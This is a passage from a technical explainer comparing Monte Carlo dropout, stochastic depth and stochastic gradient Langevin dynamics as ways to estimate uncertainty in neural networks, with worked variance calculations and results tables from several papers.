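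With 1,000 examples, p = 0.9, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, τ is 4.5, which means label noise with a standard deviation of 0.47. The variance of a regression prediction is the variance across the T passes plus 1/τ, which is the same for every input. For classification, Gal and Ghahramani set τ to 1, and the identity gives the prior implied by the weight decay. With 60,000 examples, p = 0.5 and λ = 0.0005, l² is 120, so the prior standard deviation of each weight is about 0.09. Collecting more data without changing λ therefore narrows the prior.

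Gal and Ghahramani state the result for a deep Gaussian process, a stack of probability distributions over functions, but it can equally be interpreted as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network. This interpretation requires dropout before every layer of weights. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explain in an appendix to the paper that if dropout is used before only some layers, the weights in those layers get a Bayesian treatment and the rest get single best estimates.

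### The trouble with the KL term

Step 4 is the weakest. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any single point, but q puts all its probability on separate points, so the KL divergence between q and the prior is undefined. In the appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian of standard deviation σ. If the layer has many units, these Gaussians hardly overlap, and the KL divergence splits into the weight-decay term and a term that contains −log σ². The second term goes to infinity as σ goes to zero, but it doesn't affect the gradients because it doesn't depend on M.

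Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) justified this step more rigorously in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. They proved that two repairs, smoothing the points with ever narrower Gaussians and rounding all weights to an ever finer grid, lead to the same limit once a growing constant is subtracted. This limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence, has the same gradients that Gal and Ghahramani used, so training does not need to change.

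The quasi-KL divergence can be negative, so the objective no longer gives a bound on the evidence. Hron and colleagues suggest this may be why engineers have to choose the prior by trying values on validation data instead of optimising the objective. They also leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to the posterior. The derivation therefore shows what dropout training optimises, but it does not guarantee that the resulting draws resemble posterior samples.

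### The noise at one linear unit

Take a unit that adds up activations h_j with weights w_j, and suppose the software divides the surviving activations by p. Its output is

a = Σ_j w_j h_j z_j / p

Each z_j has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so z_j/p has mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p. The masks are independent, which gives

mean of a = Σ_j w_j h_j, variance of a = ((1 − p)/p) Σ_j (w_j h_j)²

The mean-field formula had h_j²σ_j² inside the sum, with a separately learned σ_j for each weight. Dropout amounts to setting σ_j = |w_j|·√((1 − p)/p). The noise of every weight is thus a fixed fraction of its size, and the rate determines the fraction:

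| Dropout rate | Noise as a fraction of the weight | Where Gal and Ghahramani used this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | Handwritten digits |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | Carbon dioxide record |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | Carbon dioxide record, simulated agent |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | Small regression datasets |
| 0.005 | 0.07 | Small regression datasets |

In a dropout network, every weight has the same uncertainty relative to its size. Blundell and colleagues pruned their network by |μ|/σ, a ratio that varies between weights in their network but not in a dropout network. If the data don't constrain a weight, a mean-field posterior leaves its σ at the prior value, whereas in a dropout network weight decay pulls the weight towards zero and its noise shrinks with it.

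The spread also depends on how many units contribute to a logit and how much each contributes. If a two-class logit of 4 comes from four units that contribute 1 each, its standard deviation at a dropout rate of 0.5 is 2, and a draw one standard deviation below the mean gives a probability of 0.88. If the same logit comes from a hundred units that contribute 0.04 each, the standard deviation is 0.4, and a draw one standard deviation below the mean gives a probability of 0.97.

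Dropping a unit removes all its outgoing weights together, so the noise in different logits is correlated. For logits with weights w_j and v_j, the covariance is ((1 − p)/p) Σ_j w_j v_j h_j². If a unit adds the same amount to every logit, dropping it shifts them all equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In a mean-field network, by contrast, two logits computed from the same fixed activations have independent noise.

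Training does respond to the noise. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, works this out for linear regression with weights m, where the cost is

‖Y − pXm‖² + p(1 − p) Σ_j m_j² Σ_n x_nj² + p‖m‖² − 2Q·H(p)

X and Y are the inputs and labels, Q is the number of weights, and H(p) is the entropy of one mask entry in nats. This version doesn't rescale by 1/p. The second term is the total dropout variance over the training inputs, so training discourages large contributions from single units. The rate therefore determines the noise exactly only if the weights are fixed, which may explain a puzzling result from Gal and Ghahramani. They trained tanh networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide with rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The higher rate gave more uncertainty early on, but by the end of training the two were almost indistinguishable. The thesis chapter, by contrast,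 reports that lower rates reduce the uncertainty of a network of fixed size.

### The rotated digit

In their best-known classification demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the whole MNIST set. They applied dropout, at a rate of 0.5, only before the last fully connected layer. They then rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran each through the network 100 times.

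The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the first image, the logits for 1 were well above the others in every pass, so the prediction was stable. Around the middle of the sequence, the logits of different classes overlapped. Small changes in their order then greatly changed the softmax output, and the probability of a class could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Gal and Ghahramani conclude that the network should ask a person to label such an image instead of returning "5".

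The variance formula applies exactly here because only the last layer had dropout. The convolutional layers computed the same features in all 100 passes, and at a dropout rate of 0.5 the variance of each logit was the sum of the squared contributions to it. With the same weights, a rate of 0.1 would have cut the standard deviation to a third, and the logits might have overlapped for fewer images. The experiment shows that dropout can reveal a fragile prediction that a single softmax output would hide. It doesn't show whether the amount of spread was right, because it covered only one digit and one network and had no reference posterior.

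### Does the noise fall as data accumulate?

A posterior normally narrows as the data grow. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) restates Osband's 2016 objection that a dropout distribution with a fixed rate need not narrow. The paper's lemma shows that repeating every training example the same number of times, even a thousand, changes neither the best weights for the dropout cost nor the distribution of predictions.

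They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it does depend on keeping the weight decay fixed. Under Gal and Ghahramani's identity, λ should halve when N doubles, so the two networks would differ slightly. But even with that adjustment, the spread of dropout predictions need not shrink as data grows, as the linear-regression formulas show. Suppose y = 2x plus noise of variance 1, with one weight, a standard normal prior and a keep probability of 0.5. Given plenty of data, training settles at m = 2. Half of the draws then have a slope of 2 and half have a slope of 0, so the slope has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, whether there are ten thousand examples or ten million. If x² averages 1, the exact posterior after ten thousand examples is centred near 2 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

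This case is extreme because the model has only one weight, so no other weight can compensate when it drops out. Replacing the feature with 100 identical copies brings the mean to 1.98 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.20. Adding more data still changes neither.

The same problem may appear in Gal and Ghahramani's own work. They trained a simulated agent to collect rewards and had it choose each action from a single dropout pass, so that its uncertainty would make it explore. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves took 175. The dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attributed to its continued random moves.

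The dropout rate can be adjusted to the data. Engineers often try several rates on validation data, and a larger dataset will tend to favour a lower one. The thesis chapter proves that in linear regression, if the keep probability is optimised along with the weights, its best value tends to 1 as the data grow, so the dropout noise disappears, as it should.

Searching over rates means training many networks, so Gal, Hron and Kendall proposed Concrete dropout in 2017, which learns the rate by gradient descent. The obstacle is that a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful derivative with respect to p. Concrete dropout replaces it with a smooth version,

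z̃ = sigmoid((log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u)))/t)

where u is uniform between 0 and 1. With t at 0.1, the value used in the thesis chapter, z̃ is nearly always close to 0 or 1. As with ε in Bayes by Backprop, the randomness now sits in u, and the gradient can pass through to p.

The training loss also needs a term that depends on the dropout rate p. For a layer with K inputs trained on N examples, the loss includes −(K/N)·H(p), which pushes p towards 0.5, where the entropy H(p) is highest. This push is stronger in wider layers and weakens as N grows. With 1,000 inputs, the weight K/N is 1 for a thousand examples and 0.001 for a million.

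Learning the rate this way assumes that a better evidence lower bound means better predictions, which was only sometimes true in the thesis chapter's experiments. These used regression networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained at several dropout rates. For τ of 20 or 50, the bound and the test log-likelihood rose together. For τ of 10, the bound was better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, although the test log-likelihood was worse. The correlation became positive again with a thousand times as much data. Osband and colleagues add that Concrete dropout has no guarantee on how fast it improves or how far it ends up from exact inference.

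Osband's objection therefore applies to a fixed dropout rate, but not to a learned one in the limit of plentiful data. But a layer still has only one rate, so lowering it reduces the noise of all its weights in the same proportion, including weights that matter mainly for inputs the training set lacks. A true posterior would narrow where there are data and stay wide elsewhere.

### A distribution made of points

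Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of the dropout posterior. If P weights can each drop out, the posterior puts all its probability on 2^P points, which are the full weight vector and copies of it with some coordinates set to zero. Choosing the full vector therefore fixes every other point. Gal and Ghahramani had described their approximation as highly multimodal. Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that it has many modes even when the true posterior has one, and that the layout of those modes is an artefact of the method.

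Their test curve was a weighted sum of ten bump-shaped functions. They drew the true weights from a standard normal distribution and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the observations. The exact posterior is Gaussian, while dropout has 2^10 = 1,024 possible masks, each producing one curve. None of these curves matched the true one, so the dropout posterior gave the true model zero probability, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. The divergence was 3.2 nats for a mean-field Gaussian and 0.84 nats for the most flexible Gaussian.

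The zero probability is weak evidence, because any method that stores a finite list of weight settings fails the same test. That includes the usual single best estimate, SGLD with saved iterates, and even 1,024 perfect samples from the true posterior, since none of them would match the true weights exactly. Practical networks also have so many dropout masks, about 10^150 for a layer of 500 units alone, that their predictions are close to continuous.

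The complaint about layout is much stronger, because it concerns where the draws lie and would remain with any number of masks. In the example with one weight, half of the draws had a slope of zero, although the data had ruled that out. Changing the dropout rate can make those draws rarer but can't move them away from zero.

One defence is to change the prior. The thesis chapter considers a "spike and slab" prior, which sets each row of weights to exactly zero with some probability and otherwise draws it from a wide Gaussian. The approximately optimal variational distribution then resembles dropout, except that it adds Gaussian noise to the surviving rows and the chance of dropping a row depends on the data. Numerical problems prevented this from becoming a practical algorithm. Le Folgoc and colleagues similarly read ordinary dropout as a model with a prior that favours zeros. On their reading,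 the program draws the masks from that prior without ever updating them on the data, and learns only the weights.

Another response is to make the noise more flexible. In *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) multiply a layer's inputs by Gaussian noise with mean 1 instead of by zeros and ones. They learn a variance for each input and pass the noise through a series of reflections with learned directions, so that the noise on different inputs can be correlated. The draws are then continuous, and their noise is no longer the same fraction of every weight.

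They also claim that the correlations make the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior well defined, but this seems wrong. One noise value still multiplies a whole row of weights, so every draw of that row lies on a single line, to which the prior gives zero probability. Their training objective avoids the problem by adding back the mutual information between the columns of the weight matrix, which is infinite here and cancels the infinite part of the divergence. The resulting objective can be computed and optimised, but it is not the evidence lower bound for the distribution the weights are drawn from.

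### Dropping whole blocks

Recent work applies the same recipe to other kinds of random mask. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, use residual networks, in which each block adds a correction F(x) to its input x. Stochastic depth, another training regulariser, randomly skips whole blocks. With the same rescaling as in dropout, the output is

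x + (b/p)·F(x)

where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Müller and colleagues leave the skipping on at test time and average T passes. The variance of each output is ((1 − p)/p)·F(x)², as for a single unit, but now one coin flip controls the entire block and there is no averaging over its units. A network with 16 such blocks has only 65,536 versions.

Their theoretical argument follows Gal and Ghahramani's and has the same undefined KL term. They acknowledge this and call the training objective a practical surrogate for the variational one.

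They continued training three pretrained object detectors with the random masks switched on. After only brief training with the masks, the detectors tolerated drop rates of only about 0.01, so a network evidently has to learn to work with missing parts before it is a good source of draws. They compared stochastic depth with Monte Carlo dropout and with DropBlock, which removes contiguous regions of a feature map, on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The table gives the best trade-off they found for each method. Precision is mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detection, and the rejection score is higher when discarding the most uncertain detections removes more of the errors.

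| Detector | Masks | Precision | Calibration error | Rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dropout | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | DropBlock | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.653 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | Dropout | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | DropBlock | 0.473 | 0.063 | 0.771 |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
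| RT-DETRx | Dropout | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | DropBlock | 0.420 | 0.077 | 0.813 |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

Dropout had the highest precision on all three detectors, but stochastic depth always had a better rejection score than dropout. Müller and colleagues suggest that removing a whole block produces the larger variation needed to rank predictions, while removing single units disturbs the network less.

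Most rows are hard to compare because the methods differ in their rates, the layers they alter and the confidence threshold for counting a detection, which had more influence than any other setting. On YOLOv8x, for example, dropout acted on the last 15 layers at a rate of 0.20, and stochastic depth acted on the first 15 at 0.05. Dropout and stochastic depth shared all these settings only on RT-DETRx. There, stochastic depth improved the calibration error and the rejection score but had a worse Brier score (0.0061 against 0.0051), which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

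The uncertainty score in these tests was the entropy of the averaged prediction, not the disagreement between passes. This score could therefore improve because the average became less confident, even if the spread between passes added no information. On drawings, cartoons and other unfamiliar kinds of image, precision fell sharply for every method while the entropy rose only slightly, and stochastic depth behaved almost exactly like dropout.

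## How do saved SGLD iterates change a prediction?

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is random only during training, and every new input then runs through the same saved copies of the weights. How much the copies' predictions differ depends on how far the weights move during training, which depends on the step size, the minibatch size and the shape of the posterior.

### Gradient steps with added noise

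Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, built the method from two older procedures. One is stochastic gradient ascent on the log posterior. With a minibatch of n examples out of N, a step of size ε changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2) (∇log p(w) + (N/n) Σ_i ∇log p(y_i | x_i, w))

The sum runs over the minibatch, and the factor N/n scales it up to the size of the whole dataset. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the weights settle at a peak of the posterior. The other procedure, Langevin dynamics, computes the gradient on the whole dataset and adds Gaussian noise to every weight, so the weights never settle. SGLD combines the cheap gradient with the added noise:

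Δw = (ε/2) (∇log p(w) + (N/n) Σ_i ∇log p(y_i | x_i, w)) + η, with η ~ N(0, ε)

A single weight shows why the noise has variance ε when the gradient has the factor ε/2. Suppose the posterior of a weight w is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance s². The gradient is −w/s², so each step moves w towards zero by a fraction ε/(2s²), which lowers the variance v of the iterates by about εv/s². The noise raises v by ε. The two effects cancel when v equals the posterior variance s², for any small ε. With half as much noise variance, the iterates would have half the variance, as in a cold posterior with a temperature of 0.5.

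Each SGLD step also contains minibatch noise, because a minibatch gradient differs from the full one. If that difference has variance V, it adds (ε/2)²V to the variance of the step. With V = 100 and ε = 0.01, the minibatch contributes 0.0025 and the injected noise 0.01. Reducing ε to 0.001 cuts the injected variance to a tenth and the minibatch variance to a hundredth. Smaller steps also move the weights less, so a fair comparison needs runs whose step sizes have the same sum. If they add up to 1, the injected noise always contributes a total variance of 1, while the minibatch noise contributes εV/4, which approaches zero as ε shrinks.

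A standard Langevin sampler corrects for its finite step size with a Metropolis–Hastings test, which uses the whole dataset to decide whether to accept each move. Rejections become rare as the steps shrink, so Welling and Teh leave the test out. Their convergence argument requires the step sizes to sum to infinity, so that the weights can reach any region, and the squared step sizes to have a finite sum. A typical schedule is ε_t = a(b + t)^(−c), with 0.5 < c ≤ 1.

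### Burn-in, thinning and weighted averages

At the start of a run the steps are large, minibatch noise dominates, and SGLD behaves like an ordinary optimiser. These early iterates are not posterior samples. To find out when to start saving, Welling and Teh compute the ratio of the minibatch variance to the injected variance in the noisiest direction:

r = ε N² λ / (4n)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the per-example gradients. The program discards the iterates produced before r falls well below 1, which are called the burn-in.

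Consecutive iterates are almost the same, so programs usually save only some of them, which is called thinning. In one experiment, Welling and Teh separated mixed signals with a model of 36 weights, using 1,000 artificial examples, batches of 100 and 500,000 steps. The ratio reached 0.1 after about 10,000 steps. From then on, they saved a sample whenever the step sizes since the last saved sample added up to more than the step size when the ratio reached 0.1. Under their schedule, this meant saving every other step at first and every ninth by the end. Saving every iterate instead had no noticeable effect on the results.

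Shrinking steps also make late iterates more alike than early ones, so a plain average gives the end of the run too much influence. Welling and Teh weight each iterate by its step size:

p(y | x, D) ≈ Σ_t ε_t p(y | x, w_t) / Σ_t ε_t

An iterate reached with a step of 0.01 then counts ten times as much as one reached with a step of 0.001.

"Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics" compared SGLD with a Langevin sampler that used all the data and kept the acceptance test. On ten channels of brain recordings, SGLD produced 500,000 samples in 800 seconds, and the full sampler produced 100,000 in 9,000 seconds. The distributions of the weights looked very similar. On the artificial signals, the results differed for the components that the data could not determine, where SGLD had visited more modes. Both models had at most 100 weights, so these checks provide little evidence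 about large networks.

### A fixed bank of networks

Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025) describe a typical run in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer fully connected network on the MNIST digits for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), in batches of 100. They saved the weights every 100 batches, which gave 1,000 networks, and discarded those from the first 100 epochs as burn-in.

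Predicting with a bank of saved SGLD iterates uses no new random numbers. For a given input, the bank produces the same list of probability vectors every time, whereas variational and dropout networks can keep producing new ones. To get different vectors from SGLD, the engineer has to continue the training run or start another. The bank also takes up storage, and neighbouring iterates carry overlapping information.

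When the saved weights stay close to their average, each logit differs from its value at the average weights by roughly Σ_j g_j (w_j − w̄_j), where g_j is the derivative of the logit with respect to weight j and w̄_j is the average of that weight over the saved iterates. The variance of the logit is therefore roughly Σ_j Σ_k g_j g_k C_jk, where C is the covariance matrix of the saved weights. Unlike a mean-field posterior, the saved iterates include correlations between weights, through which a change in one weight can offset a change in another.

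### What a constant step does to the spread

SGLD's convergence guarantee requires a step size that shrinks to zero, but few people run it that way. Baker, Fearnhead and colleagues (2017), in *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, found that the sampler explores poorly once its steps become tiny, so they use a small constant step size instead. Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, showed that after K steps of size ε, the mean squared error of an average over the run is at most a constant times ε² + 1/(Kε). The constant step size that minimizes this bound is proportional to K^(−1/3), and the error then falls at the same rate as with the best decreasing schedule.

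An engineer has to choose a step size that suits the length of the run, and usually makes it inversely proportional to the number of training examples, N. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved that with this step size SGLD settles into a distribution close to that of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which injects no noise. The distance between the two distributions shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. In Bayesian linear regression with one weight, the distance between SGLD's distribution and the posterior does not shrink to zero as N grows.

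A one-dimensional case shows where the error comes from. Write γ for ε/2, let the log posterior have curvature A around its peak at zero, and let the minibatch gradient have a constant variance V. One step multiplies w by 1 − γA, adds minibatch noise of variance γ²V and injects noise of variance 2γ. The variance v of the iterates stops changing when

v = (1 − γA)² v + γ²V + 2γ

and solving for v gives

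v = (2 + γV) / (A(2 − γA))

The correct variance is 1/A. With 60,000 examples that each contribute a curvature of 1, A = N = 60,000. If batches contain 100 examples and the gradient variance is 1 per example, V = N²/100, or 36 million. Setting γ = 0.1/N then gives γV = 60 and v of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 33 times the correct 1/N. The injected noise accounts for only about 3% of this variance (2/62). Removing it would turn the algorithm into SGD, but the saved iterates would be spread almost as widely.

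Suppose a two-class logit is the sum of 2,500 independent weights of this kind, each multiplied by an activation of 1, and has a mean of 2. Under the true posterior, logits one standard deviation below and above the mean give probabilities of 0.86 and 0.90. With the saved SGLD iterates, the corresponding probabilities are 0.70 and 0.96.

Smaller steps reduce the error but slow the sampler down. The table shows the same weight with four step sizes. The last two columns give the time it takes for the correlation between the chain's current position and its old one to fall to about 0.37.

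| Step γ | Variance relative to the posterior | Steps to forget | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/N | 32.6 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 0.01/N | 4.0 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 0.001/N | 1.30 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.0001/N | 1.03 | 10,000 | 17 |

In this notation, Welling and Teh's ratio r is γV/2, and for small steps the variance is about 1 + r times the correct variance. At their threshold of r = 0.1, the variance is therefore about 10% too large. The step of 0.1/N gives r = 30.

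The calculation assumes that V is the same everywhere, which is exactly true in Vollmer and colleagues' model for estimating the mean of Gaussian data. In most models V changes with the weights. For linear regression, for example, Brosse and colleagues split the gradient noise into a constant part and a part that grows with the distance from the peak. The average of the iterates is also correct in the Gaussian model for any stable step size, but not in general. In a logistic regression with two weights, Brosse and colleagues increased N from 100 to 100,000. The average of the full-gradient Langevin iterates approached the posterior peak at a rate of 1/N, while the averages for SGLD and SGD stayed a roughly constant distance away.

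The same run can make other weights vary too little. Suppose the training data don't constrain some weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior, which has variance 1. Its curvature is 1 instead of 60,000, and with γ = 0.1/N the chain needs 600,000 steps, or 1,000 epochs, to lose its dependence on its starting point. The weight's variance across copies saved over 100 epochs would be about 0.03. The bank would then overstate the well-determined weight's uncertainty 33-fold and show about a thirtieth of the undetermined weight's uncertainty.

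SGLD can still predict well. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) suggests that this accuracy may come from SGLD's close link with SGD, since SGLD averages over networks in the region that SGD finds. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the spread matches the posterior, as with variational networks.

### The price of minibatches

*On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues, 2026) compares how much computation SGLD and full-gradient Langevin sampling need to reach a given accuracy. Full-gradient sampling can need less computation only when the number of examples is below one divided by the permitted error and SGLD's batches are small enough. For an error of 0.001, that means fewer than 1,000 examples. With 60,000 examples and batches of 100, the paper's formulas imply that SGLD needs about one-sixtieth of the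 computation, ignoring constant factors.

Their accuracy is measured in absolute terms, however, so a given error matters more as data accumulate and the posterior narrows. In the worked case the posterior's standard deviation is 0.004, and an error of 0.001 is a quarter of that. If an engineer instead wants the variance to be right to within 10%, SGLD needs about 3,000 steps of 100 examples, or five passes through the data, to reach a position nearly independent of where it started. A full-gradient sampler with the same error also needs about five passes, one per step, so SGLD no longer saves any computation. Welling and Teh anticipated this. They called SGLD "not a silver bullet" and estimated that it must process about the whole dataset to cross the posterior once.

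The variance also doesn't fully describe the error. For posteriors with a single smooth peak, Paulin and Whalley (2026) proved in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* that the distance from the posterior is at most proportional to the step size if the gradient noise has a finite fourth moment, and to the square root of the step size if only its variance is finite. In their example, the noise is usually zero, with very rare, huge positive or negative spikes. If a spike has a 10⁻⁸ chance of occurring at each step and the noise has a variance of 4, each spike has size 20,000. The stationary variance follows the formula above however rare the spikes are. But a run of 100,000 steps has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a spike, so its saved iterates would nearly always be less spread out than the formula predicts.

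### Reducing the gradient noise

Since minibatches add noise, one fix is to inject less. Vollmer and colleagues multiply the injected noise by 1 − γV/4, which in the Gaussian model cancels the excess variance to first order in the step size. With 1,000 examples and batches of 200, this modified SGLD was more accurate than the original at every step size they tried. It was worse with batches of 10 and large steps, because the multiplier can become large and negative. In the worked case, at γ = 0.1/N, the multiplier is −14, so the correction injects 196 times the usual variance. Injecting no noise would not be enough either, because the minibatch noise alone is already 30 times what the posterior requires.

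Control variates attack the minibatch noise itself. Baker and colleagues first run SGD to find weights ŵ near the posterior peak, and compute the full gradient there once. From then on, each SGLD step uses

full gradient at ŵ + (minibatch gradient at w − minibatch gradient at ŵ)

Both minibatch gradients use the same examples, so most of their noise cancels when w is close to ŵ. In the worked case, where the noise doesn't depend on w, it cancels completely and leaves a variance 1.05 times the correct one. More generally, the variance of the gradient falls from order N²/n to order N/n. Brosse and colleagues confirmed this on a logistic regression with 1,000 to 100,000 examples of forest-cover data. For large N, the corrected sampler also predicted better than SGLD, which was hardly distinguishable from SGD. According to *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample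 Asymptotics* (2022), the minibatch term disappears from the large-data limit when SGLD uses control variates.

These results are for posteriors with one peak and rely on the chain staying near it. *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) warns that far from ŵ the correction can make the gradient much noisier than it would be without the correction, and mentions moving ŵ during the run as a remedy. A sampler that explores several modes of a neural network would often be far from any fixed ŵ. Baker and colleagues also tried SAGA, a version that uses the chain's earlier states as the reference. It needs no separate search for ŵ, but it tended to get stuck, and on more complex problems burn-in became prohibitively slow.

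Brosse and colleagues point out that smaller steps or larger batches would also work. If the step size shrinks like N^(−b) and the batch size grows like N^a, then a + b must equal 2, and the total amount of computation is proportional to N for any such choice.

### Adapting the step

Preconditioning gives different weights different step sizes. A matrix M multiplies the gradient, and the injected noise gets covariance εM to match. For the undetermined weight above, a step 60,000 times larger would cut the time to forget from 600,000 steps to about ten. A fixed M leaves the target distribution unchanged. Practical versions such as preconditioned SGLD (pSGLD), which Li and others proposed in 2015, instead update M from recent squared gradients, as common optimisers do. Rajpal and colleagues explain that the chain then needs an extra drift term that depends on how M changes with the weights.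 This term takes a lot of computation, so most implementations omit it.

Omitting it biases the samples unless M is nearly constant wherever the posterior is high. With one weight, the chain spends too much time where its steps are short. (The formula Rajpal and colleagues give for this case has the distortion the other way round, apparently because of a change of notation.)

Rajpal and colleagues' sampler, SA-SGLD, uses one step size for all the weights but varies it over time. It keeps a running average of the squared gradient norm and, within fixed limits, shortens the step when the average is high and lengthens it when the average is low. Weighting each sample by its step size corrects for the extra samples taken in steep regions. SA-SGLD addresses the error from taking finite steps on a curved posterior, but it does not remove the minibatch noise.

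On MNIST, the benefit depended on the prior. The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct digit:

| Prior | Sampler | Loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | SGLD | 0.192 | 95.23% | 0.057 |
| Gaussian | SA-SGLD | 0.193 | 95.25% | 0.058 |
| Horseshoe | SGLD | 0.086 | 98.03% | 0.036 |
| Horseshoe | SA-SGLD | 0.080 | 98.12% | 0.035 |

The horseshoe prior concentrates most weights near zero but allows a few to be large, which creates narrow, steep regions in the posterior. SA-SGLD helped a little with this prior and not at all with the Gaussian prior. Changing the prior had a far larger effect than changing the sampler. SA-SGLD had a clearer advantage in stability, as it continued to work at step sizes around 0.5, where plain SGLD diverged.

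Zhang and others introduced cyclical SGLD in 2020 to sample from posteriors with multiple modes. Its step size follows a repeating cosine curve. Each cycle begins with large steps that can carry the weights into a new mode and ends with small steps that explore it. The bank can then contain networks from several modes, which a chain with small constant steps might never reach. Sommer, Diao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network of 11 million weights in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026). Combining several cyclical runs gave an accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 90.0% for an ensemble of ordinary networks. With a vision transformer of 22 million weights on another image set, the cyclical runs were slightly less accurate than the ensemble (76.4% against 76.9%), but gave the correct classes a higher average log probability (−0.78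 against −0.99). These tests measure only predictions, so they don't show whether the bank represents each mode in proportion to its posterior probability.

### Replacing the Langevin step

Two methods from February 2026 change the update itself. In the lattice random walk of Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, every weight moves up or down by exactly √(2γ) at each step. The gradient g of the negative log posterior only affects the direction:

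probability of moving up = 1/2 − (1/2) √(γ/2) g

The average move is −γg, as in SGLD, but an unusually large minibatch gradient can no longer produce an unusually large jump. In one dimension, if the formula always returns a value between 0 and 1, the variance settles at exactly 1/A however noisy the gradient is. With several weights, minibatch noise still affects the correlations between them.

The proviso matters when steps are large. In the worked case with γ = 0.1/N, a typical value of √(γ/2)·g is 5.5, far outside the permitted range of −1 to 1. Mensch and colleagues clip such values to the nearest limit, which reintroduces a bias. If the minibatch noise is Gaussian, the clipped walk has about 7 times the correct variance, compared with 33 times for SGLD. At γ = 0.001/N, clipping is rare and the ratios are 1.07 for the clipped walk and 1.30 for SGLD.

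Their experiments show the same pattern. They ran 2,000 parallel chains on a linear regression with 1,000 examples and 20 weights, where they could calculate the exact posterior, and measured the KL divergence between it and a Gaussian fitted to the samples:

| Batch size | Initial step | SGLD | Lattice walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 19.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
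| 64 | 0.0001 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 (all data) | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Sampling error alone gives about 0.055. The lattice walk therefore helps most with small batches and large steps, and not at all without minibatch noise. Mensch and colleagues claim that the lattice walk consistently did better than SGLD in a logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer records, but their figures include exceptions. With an initial step of 0.1, SGLD was closer to the reference for every batch size from 8 to 64. With batches of 16, its distance from the reference was 0.50, compared with 0.94 for the lattice walk. With batches of 1 or 2 and an initial step of 1, SGLD failed completely and the lattice walk did not.

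The size of the rare jumps depends on the distribution of the minibatch noise. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) models this noise as Gaussian, which the central limit theorem justifies for large batches. Some studies of SGD have suggested that the noise has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, so Mensch and colleagues also tested noise of this kind. SGLD quickly failed as they increased the noise scale, while the lattice walk remained stable.

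Sommer and colleagues use microcanonical Langevin dynamics, in which the weights move at a constant speed and the gradient changes only their direction. In continuous time, random changes of direction do not alter the distribution that the sampler settles into, as long as the noise is equally strong in all directions. Sommer and colleagues therefore inject no noise and use the minibatch noise instead of suppressing it.

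Real minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and this biases the sampler. The remedy is to rescale each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. They tested this on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very different widths in different directions, adding artificial noise to the gradient. The score is the squared error in the average of w², divided by the variance of w²:

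| Gradient noise | SGLD | Microcanonical | Microcanonical, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Different for each weight | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| Correlated between weights | 0.189 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
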